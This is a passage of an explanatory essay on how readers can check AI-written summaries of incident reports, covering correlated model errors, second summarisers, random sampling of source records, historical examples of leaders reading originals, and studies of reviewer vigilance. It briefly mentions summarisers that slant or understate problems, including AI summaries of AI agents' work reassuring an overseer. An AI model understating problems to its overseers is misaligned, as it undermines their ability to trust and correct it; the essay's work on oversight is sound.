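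The 0.2 is an illustration, and it may be too low for a pattern that makes up only 3% of the reports. If *p* were 0.8 and *r* were 0.5, both briefings would omit the pattern 72% of the time, so adding the second would reduce the risk by only eight percentage points.

The agency can estimate both numbers for the models it plans to use by planting a similar pattern in the records of 50 past weeks and running both summarisers on each week. If each model missed the pattern ten times, and both missed it in the same week six times, then *p* would be 0.2 and the joint rate would be 12%, which implies a correlation of 0.5. Six joint failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they would be enough to show that the models were not close to independent.

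### Evidence that models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set, covering 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set, covering 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

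Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but only by about two percentage points on the first set after accounting for accuracy. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Weaker models aren't a better choice, since they make more errors to begin with, but buying the two best models won't necessarily provide two independent views. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

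A 60% rate of shared wrong answers means that two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. This differs from a correlation of 0.6 in the formula above, because *r* describes how often the models fail on the same item. Two summarisers can omit the same pattern without agreeing on anything else.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) examined how well agreement predicts accuracy. Most of the study measured a model's agreement with itself over 50 attempts at each question. When OpenAI's gpt-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

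Ding also compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could plausibly be chance. These samples are small, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make correct models appear to share an error.

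In a larger study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou measured how often 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten tests, using a score where 0 is the level expected by chance. They then tried to predict which pairs would fail together from the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

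Differences in meaning between those answers did not help predict how many errors two models shared. The average score was 0.141 for the pairs most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the least alike. A measure based on file compression worked better. Two texts compress well together if they share patterns, and the researchers corrected for patterns that came only from how often each character appeared. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing such pairs makes a system more reliable. A buyer can therefore receive two briefings that read very differently but come from models with the same weaknesses.

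### Evidence closer to omissions

All three of these studies measured answers to questions rather than omissions from summaries. A summariser has to choose among thousands of facts, and there is usually no single correct choice. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring omissions. It had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, then checked which claims each summary kept.

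The models chose broadly similar information to include. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, so switching developers may do little to change what a summary includes. The models' choices correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of importance (0.35 at most), but the experts often disagreed with each other and rated types of information instead of writing summaries.

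When the same model summarised a document several times, its choices agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Running one model twice is therefore a poor substitute for using a second model. These were 2024 models, and most of the documents were short, so the figures may differ for a current model reading 5,000 reports.

Other studies have found that models resemble each other in how their summaries differ from those written by people. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) reports that every model tested tended to focus on different events from those in human-written news summaries. In *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), nine models summarised 150 novels. Seven gave more weight to the later chapters than human writers did, and this bias was strongest in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, which have different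 developers. The bias was stronger when the models had the full text than when they had only the title and author.

File order could have a similar effect on summaries of incident reports. If both models gave too much weight to the last reports, they would underreport the same sites every week, so the agency should shuffle the reports separately for each model.

### What makes two summaries independent

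Two summarisers that differ in some respects can still omit something for the same reason. The table lists four ways this could affect the near misses.

| What they share | How both could miss the near misses | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Similar training teaches both to describe safety events mildly | Use models from different companies |
| Training data | Both have learned that an event without injuries is minor | Very little, beyond testing pairs of models |
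| Prompt | Both receive an instruction to report the most serious injuries | Ask the second model for faults that recur, whatever the injury |
| Input | A severity filter removes the reports before either model runs | Use a different filter, or none, for the second model |

The input to the models matters more than the differences between them. If a filter removes all 150 reports that show the pattern, both models will omit it, however different they are. A retrieval system that gives both models the same selection of reports can cause the same problem. Giving the second model every report, in batches if necessary, costs more but exposes gaps that the filter created.

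Prompts are easier to change. A second prompt about recurring faults would probably do more to get the near misses included than a model from a second developer, because it addresses the reason they were left out. It would also create more differences, because the two models would be answering different questions. The interface should show the prompts so that the reader can tell why the briefings differ. Tieman and Markou similarly argue that, for AI agents, a comparison should cover instructions, memory and tools as well as the model.

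Using a model from a different developer is still worthwhile when a summary may be steered. For example, comparing Gemma's summaries with Llama 3's could have revealed the gender slant that Rickman found. Likewise, an overseer reading about what AI agents did should get at least one summary from a model unrelated to those agents, because two models that both tend to understate problems would both produce reassuring summaries.

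Comparing summaries would not correct errors in the source, even if the models were completely independent. If both summaries repeated one of the errors in the West Midlands Police report, their agreement would show only that both models had read the same document.

### What readers do with several answers

Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to one, two or three AI passages. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read passages naming either Britain (the correct answer) or Germany, and then answered questions about what they had read.

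When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's answer. They included 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer and then read passages that were wrong. When three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer. Seeing disagreement therefore made people more willing to keep their own answer, although most still followed the majority. Some participants may have just reported the answer in the passages, because the questions were presented as a reading comprehension test.

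Disagreement between two passages also improved comprehension, after the researchers accounted for factors such as how many passages were correct. With three passages, disagreement had no significant benefit. Participants tended to choose the answer that most passages gave, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra reading led them to skim. People also did worse on the main question when they saw a wrong passage first. An agency showing two briefings should therefore alternate which goes on the left.

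In a smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people each looked at a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to it, one with similar passages highlighted. The number of answers did not significantly affect their trust or how much work they felt they were doing. In interviews, several treated consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said they wouldn't check further if the main answer was always the same. Another took the variety of answers as evidence that the model was knowledgeable.

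Choosing the most common answer would have misled people on one of the study's questions, a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. Eight answers in a set of ten that the researchers reproduce began by naming the wrong woman. Participants in Cheng's early study also relied on small samples. One planned to trust the model if its first three answers agreed, and said they could not compare more than three.

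These studies support showing two briefings instead of three or more. But they used several outputs from one model, mostly short answers to questions, and none tested whether readers noticed omissions. When two briefings omit the same information, readers have even less to notice than when they compare two wrong answers.

### When the extra reading is worthwhile

A disagreement is most useful when it concerns a specific claim that the reader can check in the records. "The leak stayed on site" and "the leak reached a drain" can't both be true, and one report may show which is correct. A claim about 150 near misses that appears in only one briefing is just as easy to check if it has links. A difference in tone is harder to resolve, but it gives the reader a reason to look at the original wording.

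Other differences arise because 12 sentences can't cover everything. Two sound briefings might cover different topics in their last few sentences, and a reader who treated each difference as a warning would soon stop paying attention. The agency can find out how much variation is normal by running the first summariser twice on each of several past weeks. If two runs typically differ on four claims, four differences between the two models would be unremarkable, although a contradiction about a serious incident would still need checking.

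Reading a second briefing of 240 words takes about a minute at 250 words a minute. Resolving the differences takes much longer. If six claims differ and resolving each requires reading two 300-word reports, the reader has another 3,600 words to read, which takes more than 14 minutes. Lee and colleagues recommend highlighting the differences between outputs, which would save time comparing the briefings but not reading the reports.

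An analyst could do most of this work before the briefing goes out. The head would then receive the first briefing, any contradictions the analyst couldn't resolve, and every supported claim that appeared only in the second. Four such claims of 20 words each would add about 20 seconds of reading. The analyst should not drop a claim just because it seems minor, since the first summariser may have omitted it for the same reason. The agency should record how often the second briefing changes the final text. If it changes nothing for several months, the models may both be doing well or may share the same gaps. Planting a known pattern in the records would help to tell which.

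## Reading an unfiltered sample

If two summarisers overlook the same things, the agency head can look for them by reading some of the 5,000 original reports, provided that neither the summarisers nor staff with a stake in the issue choose which ones. But the head has time for perhaps ten reports a week, and most sets of ten would contain nothing about hose couplings.

### Leaders who went to the originals

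Leaders worried about filtered information long before language models, because their own staff wrote the summaries. Napoleon's commanders sent him regular reports that often lacked detail and were sometimes biased. He kept using the reports but also sent trusted aides to look for themselves. He told one to visit a corps and describe its infantry, its hospitals and the rumours going round. The historian Martin van Creveld calls this a *directed telescope*, and *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the twentieth century.

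Griffin, a US Army officer, considers the practice critical to successful command, but he chose his cases from material available at the Army's staff college, and many of them are famous commanders. Losing generals presumably had aides too, so his history is better evidence that the habit was common than that it worked. A telescope also shows only what its owner points it at, so an agency head who suspects the valves will ask for valve reports and won't come across the couplings.

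In August 1940 Winston Churchill, Britain's prime minister, asked to see intelligence in its original form instead of in digests. Desmond Morton, his intelligence adviser, chose what he saw. Churchill still liked summaries. That same month he complained to colleagues, in a memorandum called *Brevity* (Churchill, 1940), that nearly all their papers were far too long.

A minute from November 1940, reprinted in Churchill's *Their Finest Hour* (1949), is an example of how he used the originals. Army intelligence had estimated that Germany had five divisions in Romania, which could reach the Greek frontier in three or four days. Two Foreign Office telegrams, from Bucharest and Sofia, put the maximum at one division. Churchill sent the telegrams to the head of the army and asked for a careful review of the estimate. Germany didn't attack Greece until the following April. The telegrams could still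 have been wrong, since both diplomats may have heard the same rumour. The telegrams also supported what Churchill already thought, but he asked for a review instead of overruling the analysts.

Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the development of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had his staff send him carbon copies of their letters every day. Because the rule covered all letters, nobody could pick out only the flattering ones for him to see. But the staff knew he would be reading and may have written accordingly.

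In his first week as president, Barack Obama asked to see ten letters from the public every day. His staff chose them from about 10,000 messages a day, according to the website Longreads. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How many letters does the president receive daily?* quotes Mike Kelleher, who ran the correspondence office, as saying he tried to pick messages that represented both the whole mailbag and events in the news. Those aims can conflict, because most people may be writing about something that isn't in the news.

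Anyone in the mailroom could nominate a letter by pencilling "sample" on it, according to the blog Go Make Things. The staff called this sampling, though it was not sampling in the statistical sense. The New Statesman's review of a book about the letters says the chosen ones were often the most painful, picked because they had moved somebody, and credits them with shaping speeches and policy. Columbia Journalism Review's *To America, With Love, Signed Barack Obama* (2009) was more sceptical and treated the story of the letters as a sign of the White House's skill with the media. The president could learn from ten moving letters what a problem was like for one family, but not how many families had it.

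In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, Amazon's founder describes an early company meeting where the reported average wait on the customer helpline was under 60 seconds, although customers were complaining of longer waits. To check, he called the number in front of everyone and waited, he thinks, more than ten minutes. Several people at the meeting remembered a wait of about four and a half minutes, according to Business Insider's account of Brad Stone's book about Amazon.

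Even the shorter wait was strong evidence. If waits averaged a minute and varied as random waits often do, only about one caller in 90 would wait that long. But the call came during the holiday rush, so the wait might not have been typical of the year. Bezos says that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, and that the next step is to examine the data. His "usually" may be too strong, because people are more likely to retell the cases when the anecdote was right.

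### What ten records can reveal

If a pattern makes up a share *p* of the records and the reader draws *n* of them at random, then:

Chance of meeting the pattern at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* draws miss. For the near misses, *p* is 0.03. Reading times are again based on 300-word reports read at 250 words a minute.

| Reports read | Time | Chance of at least one near miss from the pattern | Chance of at least two | If none appears, the share is probably below |
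|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 26% | 3% | 26% |
| 50 | 1 hour | 78% | 44% | 6% |
| 99 | 2 hours | 95% | 80% | 3% |

The third column makes the fault look easier to notice than it is, because a single report of a slipped coupling seems like an isolated event. The head would probably need to see two before suspecting a common fault. For a 95% chance of seeing two, the head would have to read 157 reports, which would take more than three hours.

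The last column comes from solving the formula for *p*, the share at which a sample of *n* reports would contain at least one case 95% of the time. At that share, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large. So if 100 random reports contain no case, the head can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3%. For ten reports, the approximation gives 30% and the exact answer is 26%, so a problem missing from all ten could still appear in about 1,300 of the week's 5,000 reports.

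The longer a fault lasts, the more likely a weekly sample is to catch it. If the couplings kept slipping at the same rate for ten weeks, reading ten reports a week would give the head a 95% chance of reading about at least one slip. But the sample may miss a fault that appears in only one week, and a longer-lasting fault may injure somebody in the second week, before the head has read about it.

Small samples are much better at exposing a widespread slant. Suppose the summariser describes incidents too mildly in 30% of cases. Ten random reports would include at least one such case 97% of the time, and three on average. The head would then have to notice that the engineer's "we were lucky" had become "resolved locally" in the briefing. A single record can also disprove a sweeping claim. For example, one report of a serious injury would disprove "no serious incidents occurred this week".

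The sample can also test the software's own figures. According to the statement of omissions, 3,900 of the 5,000 reports, or 78%, were covered by one of the 12 sentences. If that share is right and holds steady, the head should find that about 78 of 100 random reports read over ten weeks are reflected in the briefing for their week. The head would find fewer than 70 only about 2% of the time. A result of 60 would suggest that the software counts reports as covered by vague sentences that don't really cover them.

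### Drawing the sample

In a simple random draw, every report has the same chance of selection. A *stratified* draw divides the reports into groups and takes some from each, which guarantees that small groups appear. A *severity-weighted* draw gives more serious reports a higher chance. The choice of method greatly affects whether the head sees the near misses, even if every draw contains ten reports.

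| Rule for drawing ten reports | At least one from the pattern | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all 5,000 | 26% | 3% |
| Five from the 430 with the near-miss box ticked, five from the rest | 88% | 57% |
| Weighted by the harm that occurred | 19% | 2% |
| Weighted by the harm that could have occurred | 85% | 54% |

The second row applies if staff ticked the box on all 150 reports. The last two apply if 250 other reports describe serious harm and a serious report is ten times as likely to be drawn as a minor one. Weighting by actual harm does worse than a plain random draw because nobody was hurt in the near misses. Weighting by potential harm does far better, but somebody has to judge what could have happened. If the summariser makes that judgement, it again controls which reports are sampled.

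Half the sample should therefore stay random. It will contain a lot of late paperwork, but it is the only part that can reveal a problem nobody has thought to put on the form. The 3/*n* rule also holds only for random draws, and a head who reads mostly severe reports could come to think that every site is in serious trouble. The interface should label each report with the draw it came from.

The summariser shouldn't choose the sample because it would tend to pick reports that illustrate its own summary. Site managers shouldn't choose it either, because they have an interest in how their sites look. If a manager handed over 100 reports and left out near misses, the head would find none and wrongly conclude from the 3/*n* rule that near misses make up less than 3% of reports, when the true figure is 8.6%. Staff in Obama's mailroom had no such motive, but they still favoured the letters that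 moved them.

A computer can draw the sample. After the week ends, someone outside the reporting chain, such as an auditor, picks a starting number for a random number generator. The software then draws ten reports from the full list of those received, which includes the 220 that the summariser never read. Anyone with the starting number and the list can repeat the draw and get the same ten reports, and nobody may swap a dull report for a livelier one.

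A sample can't include events that nobody wrote down. Three of the agency's 64 sites filed nothing that week, and the agency's head would do better to phone those sites, as Bezos did.

### How readers misjudge what they find

A small sample can still sway readers who know the odds. In an experiment that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people chose between pairs of gambles. Some read the odds, while others pressed buttons to see what each gamble paid, typically about 15 times in all. Those who learned from experience tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while those who read the odds tended to do the opposite.

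This is partly because a small sample often doesn't contain the rare outcome, and even a larger one usually understates how common it is. A random sample of 50 incident reports has a 56% chance of including at most one of the near misses, which would suggest a rate of 2% or less. An agency head who reads ten reports every Monday will often see no near misses and may become sure from experience that little goes wrong. A line under the sample could counter this by giving the odds in words, such as "No near misses in these ten. Up to a quarter of this week's reports could still describe one."

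When the sample does include a striking report, the reader may give it too much weight. ABC News' *President Obama Has Written Personal Checks to Letter-Writers In Need, Author Says* (2011) covers a claim that Obama sent his own money to some of the people who wrote to him. A cheque may be a kind response to one letter, but setting policy requires knowing how many people are in the same position. The agency head could likewise send an inspector to the one site whose report they happened to read, while the same coupling slips at 20 others.

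Raw reports can also mislead a reader who doesn't know the source. On 17 June 1941 Stalin received a message from an agent inside the German air ministry that preparations to attack the Soviet Union were complete. He wrote on it that the agent was spreading disinformation. Germany invaded five days later. Stalin had read the original report, which was accurate, but he interpreted it through what he already believed. An analyst who knew the agent's record might have helped, though few people could safely contradict Stalin.

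Nobody at a safety agency faces that danger, but reports there are often hard to interpret without context. "Interlock bypassed during test" may describe a reckless shortcut or a routine step in the maintenance manual, and the head can't tell which from the report alone.

### When managers visited hospital wards

The best experimental evidence on leaders who seek unfiltered information comes from hospitals, and it is discouraging. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, studied a programme in which senior managers visited the places where staff treat patients. They randomly selected 92 American hospitals, then randomly chose 24 of them to run the programme for 18 months from January 2005, and 20 completed it.

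In each round, several executives spent 30 minutes to two hours watching work in one area, such as an emergency department. They could also hold an open meeting there about safety. Managers and staff then discussed the problems they had found, decided what to do and were supposed to tell everyone else what had changed. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving.

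Tucker and Singer compared 56 areas in the programme with 138 similar areas in hospitals outside it. The change in ratings was 0.17 points less favourable in the areas with the programme, a small but statistically significant difference. Missed visits don't explain the difference, since executives visited 91% of those areas. The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11.

Results varied widely between areas. Ratings rose more where easy problems made up a larger share of those the staff solved, and where a senior manager took responsibility for more of the fixes. Where the share of easy problems was 27 percentage points higher, the rating change was about 0.27 points better. (The paper reports a full point, but that seems to be the difference between solving no easy problems and solving only easy ones.) Solving the problems that scored highest for severity and frequency made no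 detectable difference to ratings.

These comparisons are weaker than the main one, because nobody assigned the approaches at random and the figures on easy problems come from only 24 areas in eight hospitals. But the researchers' visits make the explanation plausible. At one hospital, staff pointed out that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in, and managers moved it. At another, a manager spent the whole safety meeting getting staff to rank their problems, and the department solved none of them. A safety officer at a third said that raising awareness without resolving anything becomes "a bone of contention".

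Other studies of hospital safety walks found similar results. Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* reports that the studies with the best methods found little or no improvement. Better results were associated with following up on problems, staff feeling able to speak freely, and more senior leaders taking part.

The findings only partly apply to reading reports. Tucker and Singer measured what nurses thought, because hospitals wouldn't share their incident data, so the study doesn't show whether the executives became better informed. A nurse who explains a problem to the chief executive in person also expects more than an engineer who files a form. But staff at the agency would hear that the head reads ten reports a week. If they started writing for that reader and nothing happened, they might well stop. No published trial appears to have tested whether reading original records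 helps people judge an AI summary.

### Making the reading count

Reading the sample needs a fixed time because it is easy to skip in a busy week. Tucker and Singer mention that only two of the seven hospitals that began an earlier visiting programme kept it up for three years. Obama's letters had a regular place in a purple folder at the back of the briefing book he took upstairs each night. The agency could put the ten reports before the 12-sentence briefing in the same document, so that its head forms an impression of the week before reading the summariser's account.

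The head should then compare each report with the briefing and write down the result. Three questions are enough:

- Does any sentence in the briefing cover this report?
- If so, is the wording fair to it?
- If not, would I have wanted to know?

Writing the answers down at the time matters because memories change. Bezos and his colleagues disagree about the length of the same telephone call, which is remembered as more than ten minutes and as about four and a half. A written record also lets readers combine answers from many weeks. They can learn little about a summariser from ten reports in one week, but a year's 520 would give a reasonably precise estimate of how often it treats reports fairly.

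Someone who knows the work, preferably from outside the site that filed the report, should be available to explain what it means. They should speak before the head gives an opinion. Bezos says he always speaks last in meetings because even strong-willed people start to doubt their own view after hearing his. An analyst who hears the head call a report alarming may hesitate to say that it describes a routine test. The head can note a first impression privately and see whether the explanation changes it.

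The sample can't show how common a problem is, so a worrying report should then lead to a search for others like it. If one of the ten describes a slipped hose coupling, the analyst can search all 5,000 for "coupling" and similar words, using the same access to original records that drill-down requires. Within the hour, the head might know that there were 150 such reports, which nobody would have thought to look for without the sample.

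Churchill did something similar after visiting Manston aerodrome in August 1940, where most of the craters on the landing ground were still unfilled more than four days after the last raid. He asked for every crater at any aerodrome, not just Manston, to be filled within 24 hours and for staff to report any delay to higher authority. He also suggested two mobile repair companies of 250 men each. The agency head could ask for a count of slipped couplings in every briefing until the number falls. Staff at the site that filed the report should also hear what happened, since Tucker and Singer suspect that asking staff to report problems and then ignoring the reports caused the damage.

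### Private, long and technical records

Some reports will contain medical details or the name of a whistleblower. Software can remove names and other identifying details from every report before the draw, so that nobody edits a report knowing that the head is about to read it. If removing the details would make a report impossible to understand, the cleared reviewer who opens restricted reports for the head can answer the three questions instead. The report should still count as one of the ten, because staff would have a veto over the sample if they could quietly replace any report they considered too sensitive.

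Removing the name from a report doesn't always hide who wrote it. At a site with four engineers, colleagues will know who wrote about the faulty crane, especially if the head calls to ask about it. Questions about a single report should go through the analyst, who can ask several sites at once.

Long records, such as interview transcripts and logs of an AI agent's work, are harder to sample. Reading five random pages out of 50 gives a 10% chance of including the one page that matters. It is better to draw fewer records and read each in full. The head might read one a month while an analyst reads several a week and marks the passages that the summary handled badly. The draw should pick whole records, because picking pages from the combined pile would favour longer records.

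An AI model's plain-English version of a technical record would put a summariser back between the reader and the record, though people may be tempted to ask for one. A glossary that explains abbreviations when the reader points at them does less harm, as long as the original words stay on the screen. If a report is mostly sensor readings, the head may learn more from ten minutes with the engineer who wrote it than from reading it.

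## Combining the features and testing them on real readers

None of the five features is certain to reveal the 150 near misses, but each can expose failures that some of the others miss. An agency with little reading time has to decide which features to combine and who should use them, then test whether this helps its readers catch more errors.

### Which feature exposes which failure

The table assumes that somebody uses each feature and that ordinary software computes the statement of omissions from a log.

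| Failure | Citations | Drill-down | Statement of omissions | Second summariser | Unfiltered sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the model | No | If excluded reports stay searchable | Yes | If it has a different filter | If the draw includes excluded reports |
| Invention | Yes | Yes | No | Often | Rarely |
| Distortion | Yes | Yes | No | Often | Only for the reports drawn |
| Omission | No | If the reader opens other themes | If the software groups the reports well | If the models miss different things | Widespread or lasting patterns |
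| Slanted emphasis | Sometimes, through the original wording | Through counts and contrary reports | Only if whole groups are missing | If the models lean differently | If the slant is widespread |
| Does it still work if the summary is steered? | For false claims only | If the summariser didn't choose the groups | For counts, less so for group names | If the second model lacks the same tendency | Yes |

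How far the summariser can steer readers through a feature depends on how much that feature relies on it. Citations cover only the claims the summariser makes, while a random draw gives the same ten reports whichever model wrote the briefing. Drill-down relies on the summariser only for some categories. A list of all reports from the northern site comes from the incident form, but a theme called "housekeeping" may come from the summariser.

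A buyer can find out which parts of the screen depend on the summariser by replacing it with another model and seeing what changes. The agency should have at least one feature that stays the same.

Features can also fail for the same reason. Varied wording in the reports about hose couplings could make both the grouping software and the second summariser fail, but it does not affect a random draw. The agency should therefore choose features with different weaknesses, even if one performs poorly alone.

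### A reading plan for the incident briefing

Suppose the agency head has ten minutes a week for the briefing, and a separate checker, an experienced analyst, has two hours. Ten random reports would take the head 12 minutes to read, so the checker reads all ten and the head reads two of them, which the software picks at random.

| Reader | Task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Compare each of the 12 sentences with its evidence | 36 |
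| Checker | Trace one sentence down to its counts and contrary reports | 14 |
| Checker | Open groups of reports that no sentence mentions | 20 |
| Checker | Resolve differences from a second summariser's briefing | 15 |
| Checker | Read ten random reports and compare them with the briefing | 20 |
| Checker | Correct the briefing and write a short note for the head | 15 |
| Head | Write down a view on one question, such as whether valve faults are rising | 1 |
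| Head | Read two of the random reports | 2.5 |
| Head | Read the corrected briefing and the checker's note | 2.5 |
| Head | Compare three randomly chosen sentences with their evidence | 3 |
| Head | Record the results and send the checker one question | 1 |

These times are estimates, and some are tight. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation. The checker has 36 minutes for 12 sentences that draw on 3,900 reports, so they can check only a few of the reports behind each sentence.

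The checker spends nearly half their time on reports that the briefing may have left out. The hose couplings are most likely to turn up here, either as a group that no sentence mentions or in the second briefing.

### Random sentences or doubtful ones

Suppose one of the 12 sentences is still wrong when the briefing reaches the head. Three random checks have a 3 in 12 chance, or 25%, of including it. If one sentence is wrong every week, the head has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of checking at least one wrong sentence in four weeks.

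On average, though, the head would check only one of the four wrong sentences. Three random checks a week would therefore miss most errors, but they are a reasonable way to estimate how often sentences are wrong. Over a year, the head would make 156 checks and could expect 13 of those to be of wrong sentences. That result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14% for the share of sentences that are wrong.

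These figures optimistically assume that the head recognises every error they check. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of those four drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. If the head recognised only a third of the errors they checked, the chance of finding one would fall to 8% in a week and 29% over four weeks.

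The head could instead check the three sentences that look most doubtful. This works better than random selection if the wrong sentence is among those three more than 25% of the time. An expert might manage that when errors look odd, but Yazan's participants were no more likely to check a chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones.

The checker also makes doubt a worse guide by removing the errors that an experienced analyst can see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that the errors left in AI-written research after human review are likely to be kinds that people don't spot. If the wrong sentence looks ordinary every week, a head who checks only doubtful sentences will never find it. Checking two doubtful sentences and one random one would give a 10% chance of finding it in a given week and a 34% chance of finding at least one over four weeks.

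If the head has time for only three checks, the software should pick all three at random. The head can still open any other sentence that worries them, but should record those checks separately because only the random ones give a fair estimate of the error rate.

### Staying alert when errors are rare

One wrong sentence in 12 is about 8%, and people often miss things that rare. In laboratory tests where 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target.

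Extra reviewers may not solve this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the rate. A majority vote of seven students missed more than a typical student did. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of a group will usually miss it too.

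Airports handle the problem by making threats appear more often in the images screeners check. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener receives feedback on whether they found it. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these added threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images. Screeners there had been finding 88% of the false threats, but the raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic. One reason they gave was that no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a small purse. The 88% therefore probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The raters judged only 8% of the images with the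 threat inside a bag unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with the threat among loose items in a tray.

The agency could do something similar by seeding the checker's working copy with three false sentences. This would raise the share of wrong sentences from 1 in 12 to 4 in 15 (27%) and add nine minutes of checking. The software would have to identify and remove the seeded sentences before the checker could release the briefing.

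Experiments have given mixed results on how much this helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, they found 75.6% of the letters when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and 68.0% without them. False alarms did not rise. But in another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. Planting wrong numbers in a briefing may likewise not help a checker notice a missing pattern.

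*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested inserting targets as an alternative to having two people search every image. When the share of images with a target rose from 4% to 44%, searchers reported more targets, both real and imaginary. They were not clearly better at telling real targets from imaginary ones than a pair of searchers with a third to settle disagreements. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping's team also found that people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms when targets appeared more often in the feedback images.

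More false alarms would be acceptable for the incident briefing, because each one takes the checker a few minutes to compare with the records, while a missed pattern could lead to an injury. The agency would therefore benefit from a more suspicious checker, even one who was no better at telling true sentences from false ones. However, all of these experiments used images, and comparing a sentence with a report is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

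### Making readers decide first

Researchers have also tried interrupting people before they accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing the suggestion.

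| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or press a button | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The interruptions reduced overreliance, with no significant difference between the three kinds. Still, people who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who had no AI.

Across all the questions, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate, at 57% with an interruption and 56% without. Judging by these figures, the interruptions lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%. If so, interrupting people would raise average accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A usable summariser should be wrong much less often, so interrupting the agency head makes sense only if accepting a false claim is worse than doubting a true one.

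Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such interruptions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which interruptions made people even more inclined to defer to the AI, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

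The kind of question readers are asked also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how changing a step would alter the result, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse.

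For the incident briefing, a question about assumptions might be "What does this briefing treat as minor, and why?" The head needs only one such question a week.

An agency shouldn't choose between prompts by asking readers which one they prefer. People in a separate interview study by Ghosh's team found the question about changing a step more helpful, even though it was less effective. In Buçinca's experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

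### Compulsory checks and box-ticking

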